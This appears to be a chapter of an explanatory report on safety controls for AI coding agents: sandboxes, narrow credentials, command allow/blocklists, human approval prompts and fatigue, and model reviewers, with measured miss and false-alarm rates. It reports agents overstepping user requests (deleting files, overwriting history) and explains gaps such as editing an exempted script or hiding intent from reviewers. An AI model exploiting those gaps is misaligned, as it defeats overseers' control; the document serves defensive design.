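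- On Linux, a command can start a test server and connect to it, but can't directly reach a server that runs outside the sandbox on the same machine.

Users can exempt particular commands from the sandbox, but an exemption may allow more than the user intended. Suppose the developer exempts a script that tests the shop's database. If the agent can write to the script's folder, it can change the script and run the new version with the user's full permissions. Where possible, it is safer to keep the command in the sandbox and give it access to one more folder or site.

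Developers can reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness in several ways:

Codex's cloud version separates installation from the agent's work. During setup, the container has network access and any passwords it needs to install libraries. Before the agent starts, Codex removes the passwords so that the agent can't leak them, and by default it also disconnects the network. A malicious package could still steal a password during setup, and the agent can't download another library later unless the user has enabled internet access.

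Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a password or key. When the command sends a request to an approved site, a program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real value. The command therefore can't print the secret or save it to a file, but it can still use the secret. For example, a test can still charge a card with a hidden payment key. The feature relies on an experimental setting that lets the outside program read encrypted requests.

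**Credentials should be short-lived and narrow.** If the agent's database password expires after an hour, an attacker who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. The agent could still empty the database within that hour, unless the password gives it read-only access. For preventing accidents, a credential's permissions therefore matter more than its expiry.

The developer can give the agent a copy of the project and a test database with invented customers. If the agent deletes everything, the developer loses only the work from that run. The links behind the reported loss of 48,218 files could not have reached the live project from a container that held only the copy.

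Disposable copies take time to create when the database is large, and invented data may not trigger a bug that real customers encounter. But the copies make the result easier to check. If the agent returns only a patch, as it does on SWE-bench, the developer can review the changed lines and discard the rest of the environment.

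## Permission checks before a command runs

A sandbox applies the same limits to every command, whether or not the user wants that command to run. Suppose the web shop's agent needs a connection to GitHub to download the project. It could also use that connection and the developer's credentials to upload unfinished code. A permission check can allow the download and stop the upload.

Harnesses check commands in four main ways:

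| Check | Who or what decides | What happens to an unfamiliar command |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | A list of forbidden commands | It runs |
| Allowlist | A list of permitted commands | The harness refuses it or asks the user |
| User approval | A person who reads the command | The person decides |
| Model review | A second model that reads the command and some context | The model decides |

Many products combine these approaches. Fan and colleagues' harness refuses certain commands, including `git push`, and runs certain read-only ones, such as `git status`, without asking. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users write patterns for commands to allow, refuse or ask about, and a refusal overrides the other two. Safety controls range from those of mini-SWE-agent, for which Barbaste and colleagues list only cost and step limits, to those of Codex, which has rules, a model reviewer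 and a sandbox.

Docker labels each command safe, destructive or unknown, and the user's chosen mode determines what happens next. The "strict" mode requires approval for every command. "Balanced" runs safe commands and requires approval for the rest, while "restricted" blocks the rest without prompting, which suits unattended work. "Autonomous" runs everything. Someone who writes an agent for others can also choose its mode, which Docker applies if the user hasn't set one. It is therefore safer to set the mode before running a stranger's agent.

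### What SWE-agent's blocklist is for

SWE-agent has a blocklist to stop interactive programs from hanging the run, because its original environment couldn't operate them. It rejects text editors such as `vim` and `nano`, and it rejects `python` on its own, which opens a prompt and waits for input. It allows `python test.py`, which runs a file and ends. The blocklist isn't a security measure, since the rejected programs are no more dangerous than the permitted ones.

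The list doesn't stop the agent from deleting files, as it did at the end of the pylint repair. SWE-agent relies on its container for protection. The obstacle with interactive programs seems to have been technical, since SWE-agent's later SWE-ReX package supports them.

Even as a reliability measure, a list of program names is incomplete, because a command can open a text editor without naming it. CLI Agent Spec, a guide to the problems that command-line programs cause for agents, gives the example of `git commit`, which may open an editor and wait if the agent doesn't supply a message.

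A single harness may block some commands to save the agent turns and others to stop it from changing files. *FailureMem* (2026), a system for repairing software, rejects `cd` because a change of directory wouldn't last. It also detects uses of `sed` that edit a file, to keep the agent's shell read-only.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a list of patterns purely for security, each based on a type of attack on the software supply chain. The rules apply to every agent in the system, including those that direct others. The harness also checks the lines an agent has added to the code. Each entry is easy to justify, but the list offers little protection against new kinds of attack.

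Reliability measures can work against safety. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* refuses the most destructive commands, and the user can't override this. A later stage automatically answers "yes" to questions from familiar package managers so that they don't hang, but this also removes any warning the package manager would have given before continuing.

### Why a command's text is a poor guide

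The same program can read or write depending on its arguments:

- `sed -n '1,5p' shop.py` prints the first five lines of the shop's code.
- `sed -i 's/0.2/0.25/' shop.py` changes the tax rate in the file.

Because `sed` can both read and edit files, a rule that allows it also permits edits, while blocking it also stops the agent from reading files this way. The harness can check for the option that edits the file, but then somebody has to know the relevant options of every permitted program.

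Scripts are harder to judge. The command `python tidy.py` doesn't show whether the script sorts a list or deletes a folder, and the agent may have changed the script since the user last approved it. A build command can start many other programs, and *Tools Configuration*, the documentation of a small agent project, warns that the project's guard checks only the command the agent issues, not those programs.

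A command's effect can also depend on earlier settings. A reviewer who sees only `pytest` can't tell whether the shop's tests will use the test database or the live one.

Text rules also cause false alarms. A filter that looks for "git push" anywhere in a command would reject `grep "git push" notes.txt`, which only searches a file. Docker never treats a compound command as safe, so `ls && pwd` triggers a prompt in balanced mode even though it only lists files and prints the current folder. Docker's rule is sensible because a needless prompt usually does less harm than a mistaken approval.

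These problems affect widely used products. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the command checkers of eight coding agents and found that all of them allowed some commands that broke the policy. Lists are still useful for stating a clear preference, such as GitHub's example of allowing Git but not `git push`.

### How people answer prompts

A person reviewing a command can use knowledge that isn't in it, such as whether a folder contains the only copy of some photos. But the person has to pay attention each time, and coding agents ask often. By default, Claude Code originally asked before every file edit and shell command, except for a set of read-only commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away.

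Users accept nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports a rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if only five commands in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still accept 99.5%.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts.

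This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. But about five in six dangerous commands got through even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Some testers may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared, since they weren't working on their own projects. Developers might be more careful with code they could lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an alternative to manual approval the default.

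Users also avoid prompts by writing broad rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. At least 48% of those users had a rule so broad that it permitted almost anything, such as one covering all Python commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

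Sandboxing reduces the number of prompts without relying on permission rules, because a command that can't reach anything important doesn't need the user's approval. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure doesn't measure whether users judged the remaining prompts any better.

### A second model as reviewer

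Anthropic's auto mode replaces most prompts with a model that reviews actions. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. Anthropic describes the procedure as follows:

1. File reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead without review. So do commands covered by the user's narrow allow rules, but auto mode suspends rules that would permit arbitrary code.
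2. For everything else, the reviewing model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time with written reasoning.
4. If the model still objects, the harness refuses the action and gives the agent the reason, so that it can look for a safer way.
5. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run.

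The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and injected text in a file can't reach the reviewer directly. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and tool output made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

A reviewer that doesn't see tool output can't tell whether an agent asking to cancel a job by name looked up the name or guessed it. The reviewer can examine a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the text was in a tool call. A script already in the project would be harder to judge, since its text would normally appear only in tool output.

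Anthropic measured both kinds of error on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

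The second check removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to ordinary accidents, though with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history on the server.

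Auto mode appeared to do better in the later experiment with paid testers, where it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to just 89.6%. However, these commands were clearly dangerous, and commands the user might have agreed to are harder to judge.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This was not a controlled experiment, and people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work. Another model graded the sessions.

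In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the test could show little benefit from it. The test is more informative about Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where model review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

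### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

With Codex's Auto-review, commands run inside the sandbox without review, and a separate agent reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that this changes only the reviewer and leaves those limits the same. The reviewer can also approve a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorised it, according to OpenAI's account of its own use of Codex.

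Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280. With manual approval, the user would have faced prompts for the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 of them. Codex found a safer way in four of the seven refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% is a rough measure of false alarms, although some of those refusals may have been right. In artificial tests, it caught 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases weren't serious.

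These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real incidents. OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't stop the agent from deleting the project's code inside the sandbox. LangChain offers a similar mode in its own coding agent and warns users that the mode is "an authorization heuristic" and not a sandbox.

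### What the rates mean for 1,000 commands

Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands and five are dangerous. If a check stops a share f of harmless commands and misses a share m of dangerous ones, the expected numbers are

harmless commands stopped = 995f, and dangerous commands run = 5m.

With both of Anthropic's checks, these are 995 × 0.004 ≈ 4 and 5 × 0.17 ≈ 0.9. The table applies the published rates to each method. It is only an illustration, because the number of dangerous commands is invented and the rates come from different tests.

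| Method | Harmless commands stopped or queried | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 5 |
| A person approves every command | 995 | 4.3 |
| The same, with 84% fewer prompts | 159 | 4.3 |
| Anthropic's quick check alone | 85 | 0.3 |
| Both of Anthropic's checks | 4 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI's sandbox and reviewer | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The third row assumes that all five dangerous commands still lead to a prompt. The last row assumes that 72 commands need to leave the sandbox, as in OpenAI's example, and that all five dangerous ones are among them. A dangerous command that stayed inside the sandbox would run without review.

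The table shows why Anthropic accepts more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Only about one in 19 blocked commands would be dangerous with the quick check alone, compared with about half with both checks. False alarms also disrupt work less here than with manual approval, since the agent can usually try another way without involving the user.

An average of 0.9 misses means a chance of about 61% (1 − 0.83⁵) that at least one of the five commands runs, if the reviewer judges each command independently. Model review therefore reduces the risk but does not make it safe to give an agent the password to a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

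### Running without prompts in a disposable environment

If the agent works on a copy of the project in a disposable container, the developer may decide to switch off permission prompts altogether. Docker's *YOLO Mode* makes the practical case that constant prompts interrupt people and keep the agent from finishing routine work. It also gives the main objection, which is that switching them off removes the last human check before an action.

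How much that check is worth depends on what the agent could damage. Let p be the chance that a command is dangerous, c the share of dangerous commands that the user catches, L the loss from one that runs, and t the cost of answering a prompt. Asking is worthwhile if

p × c × L > t.

Suppose p is 0.5%, c is the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment, and answering takes five seconds. Asking about every command then saves time overall only if a dangerous command would destroy more than 5 / (0.005 × 0.136) ≈ 7,350 seconds, or about two hours, of work. In a container with only a copy of the code, the loss might be a 20-minute run, so prompts would waste more time than they save. On a machine with an unsaved project or a customer database, the loss could easily be hundreds of hours.

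The argument for skipping prompts fails if the container holds real credentials or has an open network connection, because deleting the container doesn't reverse a payment or recall an email. Mistral recommends its approve-everything mode only for trusted, sandboxed environments. By default, when Mistral Vibe runs without a user who can answer prompts, it refuses every action that needs approval.

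The developer still has to review the resulting patch, and people may judge a larger decision like this more carefully than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But users may reject many of those plans because they wanted something different, so the difference doesn't show that people would notice more dangers in a plan or a patch.
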